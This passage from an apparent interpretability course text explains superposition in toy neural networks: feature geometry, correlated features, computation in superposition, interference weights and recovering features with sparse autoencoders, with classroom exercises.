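"Toy Models of Superposition" also states that the best strategy for three equal features in a plane is an equilateral triangle. For rare features, however, the losses behind the phase diagram show that an antipodal pair plus a dedicated dimension does slightly better. With the arrow lengths held at 1, both arrangements are local minima, so turning any arrow slightly raises the loss. Training can therefore settle on a triangle, which may explain some of the triangles in the larger network. Students can test this by training three features in two dimensions from many starting points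 and comparing the final losses.

### Changing one feature

The clean fractions depend on all the features being alike. To see what happens when they aren't, Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, and then varied how often one of them was active.

When all five features are equally common, their arrows form a regular pentagon. If one feature becomes more common, the other arrows move away from it, and if it becomes rarer, they move toward it. Below a certain frequency, the model stops representing the rare feature, and the other four form two antipodal pairs.

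The collapse is sudden because the pentagon and the two antipodal pairs are separate solutions, and the pairs have the lower loss once the fifth feature is rare enough. In a pentagon, even the four common features interfere with their neighbours, while in two antipodal pairs they interfere only when both members of a pair are active. Dropping the fifth feature removes the interference between neighbours, and the error from dropping it shrinks in proportion to its frequency. Elhage and colleagues also plotted the runs that ended in the worse solution, which let them trace the loss of each shape and see the two curves cross.

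"Toy Models of Superposition" presents this as a hopeful sign. Features in real networks surely differ in frequency and importance, but their geometry might still be a distorted version of the regular shapes, with occasional jumps from one shape to another.

### Jumps during training

Similar jumps happen within a single training run. Elhage and colleagues tracked each feature's dimensionality in a network that ended up with only antipodal pairs. Some features moved abruptly from one value to another or swapped places, and the loss dropped each time, slightly at first and then more. They suspected that smooth-looking loss curves in larger models are made up of many such jumps.

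Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, worked out the stages for two hidden dimensions when exactly one feature is active at a time. They proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. Training slows down near such points, which produces plateaus in the loss. For six features, three of these points are:

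| Arrangement | Arrow length | Bias of stored features | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, two features dropped | 1 | 0 | 0.111 |
| Pentagon, one feature dropped | 1.17 | −0.28 | 0.069 |
| Hexagon | 1.32 | −0.62 | 0.048 |

The hexagon stores every feature, but neighbouring features are only 60 degrees apart, so it needs a strong bias to suppress false signals. That bias turns any feature value below about 0.35 into zero. In the pentagon, this happens only to values below about 0.21.

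Chen and colleagues started training runs near the square to make the stages easier to see. The loss stayed flat, dropped suddenly, then went flat again, and the flat stretches were at levels that matched the calculated critical points. The longest sequence went from variants of the square to the pentagon. Finally, the bias of the dropped feature rose to that feature's average value, which reduced the error to 0.062.

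None of the training runs moved from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the hexagon has lower error. Chen and colleagues also used a Bayesian approach, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given the training data. With few training examples, most of the probability is near the pentagon, but it shifts to the hexagon somewhere between 600 and 700 examples. The training runs stopped at the pentagon even though they used 1,000 examples. A student who trains six features may therefore get five arrows even though a plane has room for six.

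Emerson's course project proposed to extend this work. Most students could do a simpler version by saving the weights every few hundred steps, then matching the plateaus in the loss to the shapes in the plots.

### Do the shapes survive in other models?

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and was quite likely, at least in part, a peculiarity of the toy model. In a later comment, coauthors Henighan and Olah added that the shapes often become cleaner when training lasts longer and when more features, especially rare ones, compete for the same space. A student who uses few features or a short training run may therefore see only blurred shapes.

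Changing the task can remove the small shapes. In Scherlis and colleagues' quadratic model, which computes a weighted sum of squares, all the features that share dimensions belong to one large block, and each overlaps with many others.

Both kinds of arrangement can use all m dimensions. In one large block, the network can divide the dimensions among features in any proportion, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its share. With small blocks, the shares within each block must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale each block separately. The quadratic model's loss already favours squared lengths proportional to the shares, so the large block's restriction doesn't increase its loss. Scherlis and colleagues think that the ReLU autoencoder benefits from being able to scale blocks separately.

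The difference matters for interpretability because one can rotate the hidden space so that each axis mixes only a few features when the blocks are small, but not when there is one large block.

Network size may also matter. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained ReLU autoencoders with up to 8,192 identical features. As the networks grew, the interference at each output came to look like random noise with a bell-shaped distribution, and no small group of features contributed most of it. In an antipodal pair, by contrast, all the interference a feature receives comes from its partner.

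In these large networks, the loss depends only on the strength of a feature's own signal, the bias and the total amount of noise. When the true signal is scaled to strength 1, the variance of the noise is at least n/m − 1 times the variance of a single feature. For five features in two dimensions, this factor is 1.5, which equals the pentagon's sharing score.

To show that the finer details make no difference, Cowsik and colleagues built a set of weights by hand that reaches this minimum. They used a table of 1s and −1s whose rows are orthogonal, which gives the weights an intricate pattern. After they tuned the signal strength and the bias, the loss of the hand-built weights was essentially the same as that of the trained networks, whose weights show no such pattern.

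This seems to conflict with Elhage and colleagues' view that the number of hidden dimensions hardly matters. In a large network, many features are active at once even if each one is rare. At p = 0.01, about four of 400 features are active at once, compared with about 82 of 8,192. Interference then adds up from many sources, and keeping it within small blocks may no longer help. Cowsik and colleagues found less uniform weights in smaller networks with rare features, which fits this explanation. But they also used separate weights for writing and reading features, so size may not be the only cause.

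To distinguish geometric shapes from random noise, students can divide each feature's largest squared overlap with another feature by the sum of its squared overlaps with all other features. The result is 1 for an antipodal pair, 0.5 for a triangle and 0.44 for a pentagon. It is about 0.002 if the overlaps of 8,192 features look like random noise.

Ivanov and colleagues seem at first to confirm the shapes. They trained 3,200 toy models with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 hidden dimensions, and found that the features' dimensionalities added up to nearly m, the number of hidden dimensions, throughout. They then proved that if the total is exactly m, the features split into tight frames at right angles to one another. This description covers the triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and antiprisms in the original paper.

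The theorem also covers a single large block, so a total near m shows that a network uses its dimensions efficiently, but not that it contains polygons. For example, 30 antipodal pairs of unit-length arrows give F = 2I, where I is the identity matrix, and so do 60 unit-length arrows spread evenly over all 30 dimensions with no antipodal pairs. Every feature has D = 1/2 in both networks, which can be distinguished only by the individual entries of WᵀW.

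The shape also depends on the loss function. If the loss counts errors only on active features, and only one feature is active at a time, nothing pushes the arrows apart, so no polygon is better than another.

### Looking for polygons in language models

There seems to be no published case of a language model arranging *unrelated* features in neat polygons, though students who have seen a pentagon appear from random starting weights may expect it to. Related features, such as the days of the week, can form circles, but probably because of the relationships between them. Later sections discuss this cause, which differs from the one in the toy model.

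The best evidence for regular shapes outside toy models comes from classifiers. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* notes that equiangular tight frames have appeared in the final layer of some overtrained networks. In these frames, of which the triangle and tetrahedron are small examples, every pair of directions overlaps by the same amount. But the directions in those networks represent output classes, and there are usually fewer classes than dimensions, so the regularity has little to do with a shortage of dimensions.

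The toy results give reasons to doubt that the polygons carry over to language models, where features differ in frequency and many are correlated. The shapes are cleanest when all features are identical, and changing the frequency of one feature in five is enough to distort them or break them up. With thousands of features, the overlaps can look like noise even when the features are identical. Neither result rules out small blocks in a language model.

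Checking directly how a language model arranges its features would require the true feature directions, which nobody has. Researchers estimate them with sparse autoencoders, but a good score doesn't guarantee that the estimates are right. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests. The angles between such directions would be weak evidence of how the model arranges its features.

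## What correlated features change

The basic exercise makes features independent, but real features rarely are. A page that mentions December, for example, is more likely than most to mention Christmas. Such correlations affect which features have overlapping directions, and can make the overlap useful.

### Generating features that co-occur or exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues changed only the rule that decides which features are zero. In a correlated set, a single random draw makes every feature zero with probability S and every feature active otherwise. Each active feature still gets its own value between 0 and 1. In an anticorrelated set, every feature is again zero with probability S, but otherwise only one randomly chosen feature is active.

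At the same S, a feature in an anticorrelated pair is active half as often as one in a correlated pair, so students should allow for this difference when comparing runs. The correlation between two features that always co-occur is 3(1 − p)/(4 − 3p), which is 0.74 at p = 0.05 and 0.6 at p = 0.5. At p = 1 it is zero, because both features are always active and only their values vary, independently of each other.

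McDougall expects mostly anticorrelated features in real models because any input contains only a few features, but that reason is weak by itself. If every input had exactly 20 active features chosen at random from 10,000, the correlation between any two would be only −0.0001. Strong anticorrelation needs some other cause, such as a sentence being in French and therefore not in German.

### Where the arrows go

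Four rare, independent features in two dimensions form two antipodal pairs, and any feature can be paired with any other. Elhage and colleagues found that when the four features consist of two correlated pairs, features that co-occur sit at right angles, and each is opposite a feature from the other correlated pair.

With arrows of length 1 and no bias, an antipodal pair of independent features adds only p²/3 to the loss, because it makes errors only when both features are active. If the two features always occur together, the pair adds p/3. That is 20 times as much at p = 0.05, and the same as the loss from dropping one of the features.

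With two anticorrelated pairs, the model does the reverse and places the features in each pair opposite each other. These features are never active together, so sharing a dimension does not increase the loss.

Correlated features also tend to be at right angles in larger models. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with ten hidden dimensions on two correlated sets of ten features. The 20 features had to share the ten dimensions, but the features within each set were nearly orthogonal. If real networks do the same, researchers could ignore superposition on inputs where only one such set is active and use standard tools such as principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most.

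With two sets of three features in three dimensions, the network first learns a PCA-like solution. It often ends up arranging the features as an octahedron whose opposite corners belong to different sets.

Two dimensions don't have enough room to do this with three correlated pairs, so the six arrows form a hexagon, with the two members of each pair side by side. Because the two are always active together, neither causes a false signal while the other is absent. Their overlap only makes both outputs too large, and shorter arrows or a negative bias can partly correct that.

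Correlations also make separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared the angles between class directions in ten toy models for each type of data. With six classes in two dimensions, the average similarity between models was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for correlated pairs and 0.92 for a global correlation. Elhage and colleagues had considered detecting polysemantic neurons by checking whether different networks group different features together. That test would fail if correlations led every network to group the same features.

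### Merging into principal components

When the network has room for only one of two correlated features a and b, it stores their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discards the difference, (a − b)/√2. Both outputs then depend only on the sum. For example, if a is 0.9 and b is 0.3, the network might output 0.6 for each.

Elhage and colleagues showed this with the three correlated pairs in two dimensions, by varying how often each pair was active:

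| Approximate p | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 | Hexagon, no pairs merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | One pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | Two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | All three pairs merged |
| Above 0.5 | Closest to PCA |

As p rises, the features merge even though their correlation falls. Different pairs become more likely to be active together. When a given pair is active, the chance that at least one of the other two is also active rises from about 10% at p = 0.05 to 75% at p = 0.5. Interference between pairs therefore causes more error, while merging a pair loses only the difference between its two values, which accounts for 13% of the pair's variance at p = 0.05 and 20% at p = 0.5.

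### Compressing the words of Wikipedia

These artificial sets have a very simple correlation structure. Prieto and colleagues took the correlations from real text instead, in a setup they call Bag-of-Words Superposition. Each feature is a word, with value 1 if the word appears in a stretch of text and 0 otherwise. The experimenter still knows the true features but no longer decides which ones occur together.

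The main experiments use WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and its 10,000 most frequent words, excluding common function words. Each example records which of these words appear in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. There are 1,621,198 examples for training and 180,133 for validation.

Prieto and colleagues used the usual ReLU output model with equal feature importances, and a linear version as the baseline. They varied the number of hidden dimensions and the weight decay, a training setting that pulls all weights towards zero.

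### How interference can help

Suppose two words always appear together with equal values. A network can store both in one dimension with weights of 1/√2. When both words are present, each output gets 1/2 from its own word and 1/2 from interference by the other, for a total of 1. When both are absent, both outputs are 0. The reconstruction is therefore perfect even without a ReLU.

This is consistent with the earlier result that sharing never helps in a linear model, because that result assumed independent features. With the best weights and bias, a linear model's error is the total variance of the principal components it leaves out. If the features are independent and have equal variance, all the components have the same variance. Correlation concentrates the variance in fewer components, and the rest may have almost none.

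For example, a linear model with two hidden dimensions can perfectly reconstruct twelve features whose values vary only within a two-dimensional plane. If all twelve play equivalent roles, each feature direction has a squared length of 1/6. A feature's own signal then supplies one-sixth of its deviation from average, and interference from the other eleven supplies the remaining five-sixths.

Merging co-occurring features was less useful in the 2022 experiments because each feature still had an independent strength, and merging lost that information. This loss doesn't arise for two words that always appear together, because they have no such difference.

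Prieto and colleagues tested the idea on twelve artificial features with circular correlations, like months that mostly co-occur with their neighbours. With fewer than six hidden dimensions, the ReLU model learned the same circular pattern as the linear one. With six to ten dimensions, enough for six antipodal pairs, it switched to such pairs and relied on the ReLU. With twelve, every feature had its own dimension and the circular pattern disappeared.

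### What the ReLU still does

In the Wikipedia model, the word "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly independent dimension. The model hardly reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input, but in real text its recovery score R² is above 0.5, because related words such as the band members' surnames contribute to the output for "Beatles". This context improves the reconstruction in 81% of the validation examples that contain the word.

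When the same words appear without "Beatles", their contribution would be a false signal, but the ReLU and a negative bias suppress it. This also weakens the output for a word that appears in an unusual context. "Christmas", for instance, comes out at only about 0.2 on its own, and closer to 1 when words such as "December" are also present.

Prieto and colleagues say that a feature is in *linear superposition* if its direction overlaps with others but a linear decoder can still recover it. The months are in linear superposition in their model with 1,000 hidden dimensions, because a linear decoder reaches an R² of 0.98. The best linear decoder scored 0.5 for two independent on/off features sharing one dimension.

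Most words in the model still depend on the ReLU. With 800 hidden dimensions and a threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The remaining 5,405 apparently met neither test. So helpful interference adds to the standard account of superposition but doesn't replace it.

### When clusters and circles appear

With 200 hidden dimensions, the words formed clear clusters, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters weakened as the number of dimensions rose to 800, but returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

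A tight bottleneck encourages clusters because the network can't give most words their own direction, so it stores what related words have in common. Weight decay also encourages clusters because shared directions need smaller weights. Storing n features separately, with arrows of length about 1, gives a total squared length of about n, compared with m for storing only m principal components.

The evidence for the clusters is mostly visual. It comes from UMAP, a method that plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together. Two other plotting methods gave similar clusters, but such plots can exaggerate the gaps between groups.

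Words that the network stored poorly, with an R² below 0.3, still clustered by meaning. The network had learned which words they tend to occur with, but it could not reliably recover whether each one was present.

The months formed a circle in calendar order in both the raw data and the trained weights. Each month co-occurs most with its neighbours, and the network learned that pattern. As the number of hidden dimensions grew, the months' directions became nearly perpendicular to each other, while the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered arrangement for longer. This fits the finding in "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) that correlated features become orthogonal when there are enough hidden dimensions.

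Prieto and colleagues found clusters and circles again in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and in a small transformer, the type of network behind language models. They trained the transformer to report which words had already appeared, rather than to predict the next word, so the result is only indirect evidence about language models.

Circles can have other causes. A network trained to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, arranges them in circles because sines and cosines are useful for the calculation. The numbers in its training data are not correlated. Explaining a circle therefore requires checking whether its features co-occur.

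### Interference is not always noise

When features are independent, interference is noise, because feature j's contribution to output i can't help predict feature i. A good network therefore spreads its features as far apart as possible. Students can easily leave the basic exercise believing that this applies to correlated features too.

When features are correlated, one feature's contribution to another's readout can be evidence that the other is present. "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive overlap between them can improve the average reconstruction. "Toy Models of Superposition" already covered part of this, finding that correlated features sit side by side when there are too few dimensions to keep them orthogonal, and describing PCA and superposition as complementary. Students who do only the basic exercise don't see these effects of correlation.

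Shi and colleagues point out that the arrangement of features depends on their full distribution and on the training objective, not on correlation alone. They add that merged features may count as a failure under a method that looks for a separate direction for each property, even when merging reduced the network's loss.

### A classroom version

A class can start with twelve artificial months, using the recipe from Prieto and colleagues:

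```
angle = 2π * random_month / 12 + noise    # noise: normal, std 0.1
for k in 0..11:
    score = 5 * cos(angle - 2π * k / 12) - 2
    x[k]  = 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(-score)), else 0
```

Each month is active in about 36% of examples. Months half a year apart are active together in about 0.5%, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent. Before training, students should draw the arrows they expect with two hidden dimensions and say what they expect with six and twelve. The paper's results suggest a circle in calendar order with two dimensions, six antipodal pairs with six, most likely of months half a year apart, and twelve directions at right angles with twelve.

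The class can then replace the artificial data with real text, recording whether each word is present rather than how often it occurs. Students should divide the text into training and validation parts before making overlapping 20-line blocks. Otherwise, some validation examples will share 19 of their 20 lines with a training example.

This time, students predict where the twelve month words will fall when they plot the trained feature directions along their first two principal components. With about 1,000 hidden dimensions and 10,000 words, they should expect a rough circle. The order of the months is better evidence than the roundness of the circle. Twelve points can go around a circle in almost 20 million orders, ignoring rotations and reflections, so calendar order is very unlikely to arise by chance.

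Students should make the same plot from the raw data to see that the circle was in the data before training. As a control, they can shuffle each word's column separately and retrain. Shuffling keeps each word's frequency the same but removes the correlations, so the calendar order should disappear too.

Finally, students can compare how well the trained network reconstructs the word "Christmas" alone and a full passage about Christmas. The paper's results suggest that it will usually reconstruct the passage better, whereas anyone who still thinks of interference as noise will predict the opposite.

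## From storing features to neurons that compute

Nearly all the networks so far take in feature values, compress them and return them. A language model also has to compute new features from old ones, and it does much of this with neurons. The basic toy model can't show how neurons do this, because it only copies its input and its hidden layer has no neurons in a meaningful sense.

### Why the basic model has no real neurons

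Take a trained network and rotate its hidden space, which replaces W with OW for some rotation matrix O. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and

(OW)ᵀ(OW) = WᵀOᵀOW = WᵀW

because OᵀO is the identity matrix. The rotated network therefore gives the same output for every input, although each hidden unit now responds to a different mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues compare this model to the parts of a language model that also lack a privileged basis, such as the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer's layers read from and add to.

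In the earlier example, where each of the two features has its own hidden unit, the 45-degree rotation turns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

Adding a ReLU to the hidden layer removes this freedom. When only feature 2 is active, with value 1, the ReLU changes the rotated hidden vector from (−0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0.71), and the network outputs 0.5 for both features. The unrotated network still works perfectly because its hidden values are never negative. The individual axes now matter, so it makes sense to call them neurons and ask what each one responds to.

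### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

The rotated features show that a neuron can respond to several features even when the layer has room for all of them, though students often take such a neuron as a sign that the layer has run out of room. Lawrence Chan's *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (2024) describes several ways polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

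Chan gives the example of a small network that multiplies two numbers. A natural way to compute xy is to approximate (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtract the second from the first. Each neuron then responds to both x and y, but there are only two quantities to represent, so they don't have to share a dimension. In a case like this, some rotation gives every feature its own axis. No rotation can do that when there are more features than dimensions, so a method that searches for the right rotation can't resolve superposition. Chan still thinks superposition probably causes a substantial part of the polysemanticity in real networks, and had no concrete example of one where polysemanticity had another cause.

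The choice of test inputs can also make a neuron look polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that inputs about different concepts may share a word form. A neuron that is active for both river banks and savings banks might simply detect the word "bank".

Polysemantic neurons can arise by accident. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues found them in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and called this incidental polysemanticity. Their simplest model resembles the basic autoencoder, but has one active feature per input and a penalty on the size of the hidden activations. The penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount at each step, while the reconstruction loss enlarges weights in proportion to their size. Each feature's largest weight therefore outgrows its others, which shrink to zero, leaving the feature on one neuron.

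In a model with n features and m neurons, two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half of the time, these weights have opposite signs. The features then form an antipodal pair, the output ReLU removes the false signals, and nothing pushes them apart. This predicts about n²/(4m) shared neurons, which is 64 for 256 features and 256 neurons. Even with 4,096 neurons, about four would be shared. The experiments roughly matched this formula.

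These pairs overlap, so they satisfy Prieto and colleagues' two-part definition of superposition, but a shortage of dimensions can't be the cause. The result probably depends on the features never occurring together. If they sometimes did, the overlap would cause errors, and training would tend to separate them.

### A ReLU in the hidden layer

The exercise's first model with real neurons keeps the same task and adds one ReLU:

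h = ReLU(Wx)
x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Students can now read W directly, because each row lists the features that one neuron responds to. A common plot stacks each neuron's weights in a bar, with one colour per feature, so a bar with several colours shows a polysemantic neuron.

Elhage and colleagues used models with ten features and five neurons, where feature i has importance 0.75^i. Such small models were hard to train, so the researchers trained 1,000 at each sparsity and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features are common, each neuron represents one feature. As features become rarer, some neurons become polysemantic, meaning they represent several features, while others still represent one. Eventually, most neurons are polysemantic. A particular set of neurons typically represents each feature in superposition. Over some ranges of sparsity, the best network always has the same pattern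 of weights.

A serious weakness of this model is that copying a number doesn't require a hidden ReLU. The ReLU doesn't help with the task, so training leads to networks that bypass it where possible. In the rotated example above, adding 0.71 to the first neuron keeps both hidden values nonnegative, so the ReLU never changes them. Output biases of −0.5 and 0.5 then cancel the shift, and the rotated network copies its inputs exactly again.

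When Elhage and colleagues trained models with a hidden bias, the bias became positive and the models behaved linearly. Models without a hidden bias but with enough features produced a similar effect by averaging over many of those features. The neuron-aligned patterns are real, but they depend on the experimenter blocking these ways of avoiding the ReLU's nonlinearity.

### Computing absolute values

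The next model has a task that requires the hidden ReLU. Features now range from −1 to 1 when active, and the network must output the absolute value of each. The input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)
y' = ReLU(W₂h + b)

Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of one feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Elhage and colleagues first trained a network with three features and six neurons, and it learned this arrangement, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and one for its negative values.

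"Toy Models of Superposition" then used 100 features and 40 neurons, enough for only 20 features at two neurons each. Every neuron served a single feature when features were common, but when they were rare enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. It probably didn't get close to all 100, since feature importance followed 0.8^i, making the fiftieth feature less than 1/50,000 as important as the first.

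At intermediate sparsities, neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic while others became highly polysemantic. Many neurons had one primary feature with a large weight and several secondary features with small ones. The inputs that activate such a neuron most strongly nearly all contain its primary feature, so a student who looks only at those will think the neuron has one meaning. Researchers have seen a similar pattern in language models, where many neurons seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones.

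Before comparing weights, students need to rescale them. Doubling all of a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights does not change the network's output, so a large input weight means little by itself. Elhage and colleagues scaled each neuron so that its largest input weight had size 1.

### One neuron shared unequally

In one of these networks, Elhage and colleagues traced how two features, a and b, can share a neuron. The obvious method uses input weights of 1 for a and −1 for b, and sets both output weights to 1. The neuron then responds to positive values of a and negative values of b, but either one also produces an equally strong false signal in the other's output.

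The trained network instead used weights like 2 and −1/2 on the way in, and 1/2 and 2 on the way out. Each feature's two weights still multiply to 1 in size, so its own signal comes out correctly, but the interference is now lopsided:

| Active feature | Neuron | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (should be 0) |
| b = −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 (should be 0) | 1 |

Feature b now causes only a small error in a's output, but a causes a large error in b's. A second neuron removes the large error by inhibiting b's output whenever a is positive. If it subtracts 4a, the false 4 becomes 0, and if it subtracts more, the output ReLU still gives 0.

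The remaining errors mostly occur when both features are active. For example, when a is 1 and b is 0.5, b's output should be 0.5, and another neuron supplies that amount. But the shared neuron adds 3.5 and the inhibiting neuron subtracts 4, so the output is 0. This is a good calculation for students to do by hand, because looking at either neuron alone would mislead them about what the network computes. A few weights in the trained network don't fit this pattern, and Elhage and colleagues thought they acted as small biases that apply only on some inputs.

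### Computing needs more width than storing

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) distinguished two kinds of superposition. Representational superposition compresses features the network has already computed. In computational superposition, neurons extract or combine more features than there are neurons. They considered the second kind more complex and less well understood.

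Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that the two differ greatly in cost. Their main task is to compute a list of n ANDs, each of which is 1 when both features in a given pair are active. Inputs and outputs are both compressed, and at most two input features are active at once. Ignoring constants, the widths are:

| Task | Width | For n = 1,000,000 |
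|---|---|---|
| Store n features | log n | 14 |
| Compute n ANDs, minimum | √(n log n) | 3,700 |
| Compute n ANDs, known construction | √n · log n | 14,000 |

The minimum comes from a counting argument. A network might have to output n ANDs in any of n! orders, and its parameters must specify the right one, which takes about n log n bits. A network with a fixed number of layers of width m has on the order of m² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, m² must be at least of order n log n. The same argument applies to a network that only reorders its features. So although a layer can store exponentially many features, a network of width m can compute at most about m²/log m of them in this setting.

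For inputs that appear in few ANDs, the construction gives every AND its own random set of neurons. Each of the two input features adds 1 to the neurons in that set, and a bias subtracts 1, so after the ReLU these neurons are active only when both features are present. The sets overlap a little, which creates false signals. Averaging over each set and applying a threshold removes them.

The minimum applies to a single architecture that must be able to handle any list of ANDs. Shi and colleagues stress that one particular list may need much less. They describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes the AND of every pair among d compressed features with a width of about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is only about 40 for a million ANDs, but the omitted factors can be enormous. A related construction with uncompressed inputs has a width of order log⁸ d, or about 25 billion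 for a million inputs.

Hänni and colleagues also showed that a linear readout can recover every pairwise AND from suitable random networks. A probe that finds an AND in a layer therefore doesn't show that training put it there or that the model uses it.

### The compressed-computation dispute

Showing that training finds such solutions is harder. To test a method that splits a network's weights into parts, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, built a network with 50 neurons that had to compute the ReLU of 100 features. The network had a lower loss than one that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. They called this compressed computation, and suspected that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition because the solutions seemed to depend less on sparsity than expected.

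Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network places its 100 features along random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and a skip connection carries them past the neurons to the output. The directions overlap slightly, so each feature's output also picks up small amounts of the others. The neurons have to correct this, which is equivalent to training a plain network on the target

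y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M mixes the features. Bhagat and colleagues could then vary M separately:

- With M set to zero and sparse inputs, the network no longer beat the simple solution, whose average loss per active feature is 0.083.
- A network trained with mixing went back to that loss as soon as they fine-tuned it without mixing. Mixing therefore hadn't just helped training find a better solution.
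- Stronger mixing improved the loss up to a point, after which the loss rose again.
- The neurons' weights lay mostly in the 50 directions that M amplifies most.

This is strong evidence that the original advantage depends on mixing, although Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs without error bars. The explanation is also incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues derived from M alone beat the simple solution but didn't match the trained network.

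Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the skip connection, so that M is zero, and changed the loss. With squared error, the network still computed half the functions and ignored the others, but with the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 1/2. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen, so the loss penalizes ignoring a feature completely much more heavily. Heimersheim is an author of all three papers, so they are more a series of corrections than a dispute.

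Dividing the error's standard deviation across features by its mean measures how unevenly the error is spread. This ratio is 1 if half the features have no error and the rest have equal errors. It was 0.999 with squared error and between 0.028 and 0.046 with every higher exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8.

In the new solution, each feature has a code, the set of five to seven neurons it strongly activates, and each neuron responds to ten to twelve features. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature with a code of the same length, the second feature always had the largest output. They also replaced the trained weights with a version that keeps the codes but has only three adjustable numbers. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, compared with 28 times for the simple solution.

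The two later papers are compatible. The original network probably didn't compute in superposition, but a very similar one can when the loss penalizes large errors heavily enough. The computation is approximate because the outputs are systematically too small, which limits false signals in inactive features.

Rare features and a shortage of neurons are therefore not always enough to make a trained network compute in superposition. The absolute-value model learned to do so with squared error, perhaps because it has an output ReLU that removes negative interference, which the compressed-computation model lacks. To test this, a class could predict which versions of the 50-neuron network will ignore half the features, then train it with and without an output ReLU, using each of the two losses.

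### Interference weights

Superposition also affects the connections between features. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) show this in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from Anthropic. They treat the basic toy model as a very simple circuit that connects each feature to itself, rather than as a store for features. The ideal table of connections is the identity matrix. The trained network has WᵀW instead, and its off-diagonal entries, called interference weights, connect unrelated features. These weights affect the output, but they exist only because the features share dimensions, and they don't help the network with its task.

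The first experiment used 100 features, 20 hidden dimensions and features active 2% of the time. Olah and colleagues stopped training early because the result looked more like a real language model. WᵀW has 100 diagonal entries, which do the copying, and 9,900 others. To tell useful weights from interference, they removed weights one at a time and measured the change in loss. They also trained a second network from a different random start and plotted its weights against the first network's. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. An earlier Anthropic study of a one-layer language model had found a similar pattern in the weights from features to output words.

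Students can make the same plot from two separately trained copies of the toy model, and should predict what it will look like before they make it. The comparison is less reliable when features are correlated, because correlations make the two copies more alike.

In this first model, most useful weights are larger than the interference, so a size cutoff would nearly separate the two. For a more realistic case, Olah and colleagues trained a network to imitate y = ReLU(Ax + v), where A is a sparse random matrix of connections, with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Some useful weights in this network are no larger than the interference, so a cutoff would either discard real connections or keep false ones.

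This is a problem for anyone who wants to read a model's circuits from its weights. The false connections would remain even with a perfect list of features. Anthropic designed its attribution graphs, which trace how features produce an output on one input, largely to avoid interference weights. But a description of how the model behaves on all inputs has to account for them.

Testing every weight in a large model would take too much computation, since ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues therefore tried signs of a real weight that are easier to compute, such as its size, how often it has an effect and how large that effect is on average. These signs looked more promising for finding the weights that affect the loss most than for finding every real weight. They ask readers to treat all of the note's results as preliminary.

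It also leaves open whether safety researchers can ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think they probably can when studying what a model is trying to do, but they aren't fully convinced. Interference weights may help explain why small, deliberate changes to an input can fool a network, and anyone studying that problem would need to include them.

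## Recovering known features with a sparse autoencoder

Up to this point, students could read the feature directions from the toy model's trained weights. A language model's weights have no such list of features, so researchers try to work out the directions from the model's activations. Students often practice this at the end of the exercise. They save the toy model's hidden vectors for many inputs, then train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on those vectors to find the columns of W without using W itself.

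### Training the autoencoder

The toy model compresses its input, but an SAE expands it. From a hidden vector h, it computes a longer list z and then uses z to rebuild h:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)
ĥ = Dz + c

Researchers call the units of this longer list latents. As arena-in-12-weeks' *SAEs on real models* explains, a feature is a property of the data, while a latent is a direction that the SAE learned and may not match any feature. The direction of latent j is column j of D, which has length 1. The loss, averaged over hidden vectors, is

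L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_j z_j

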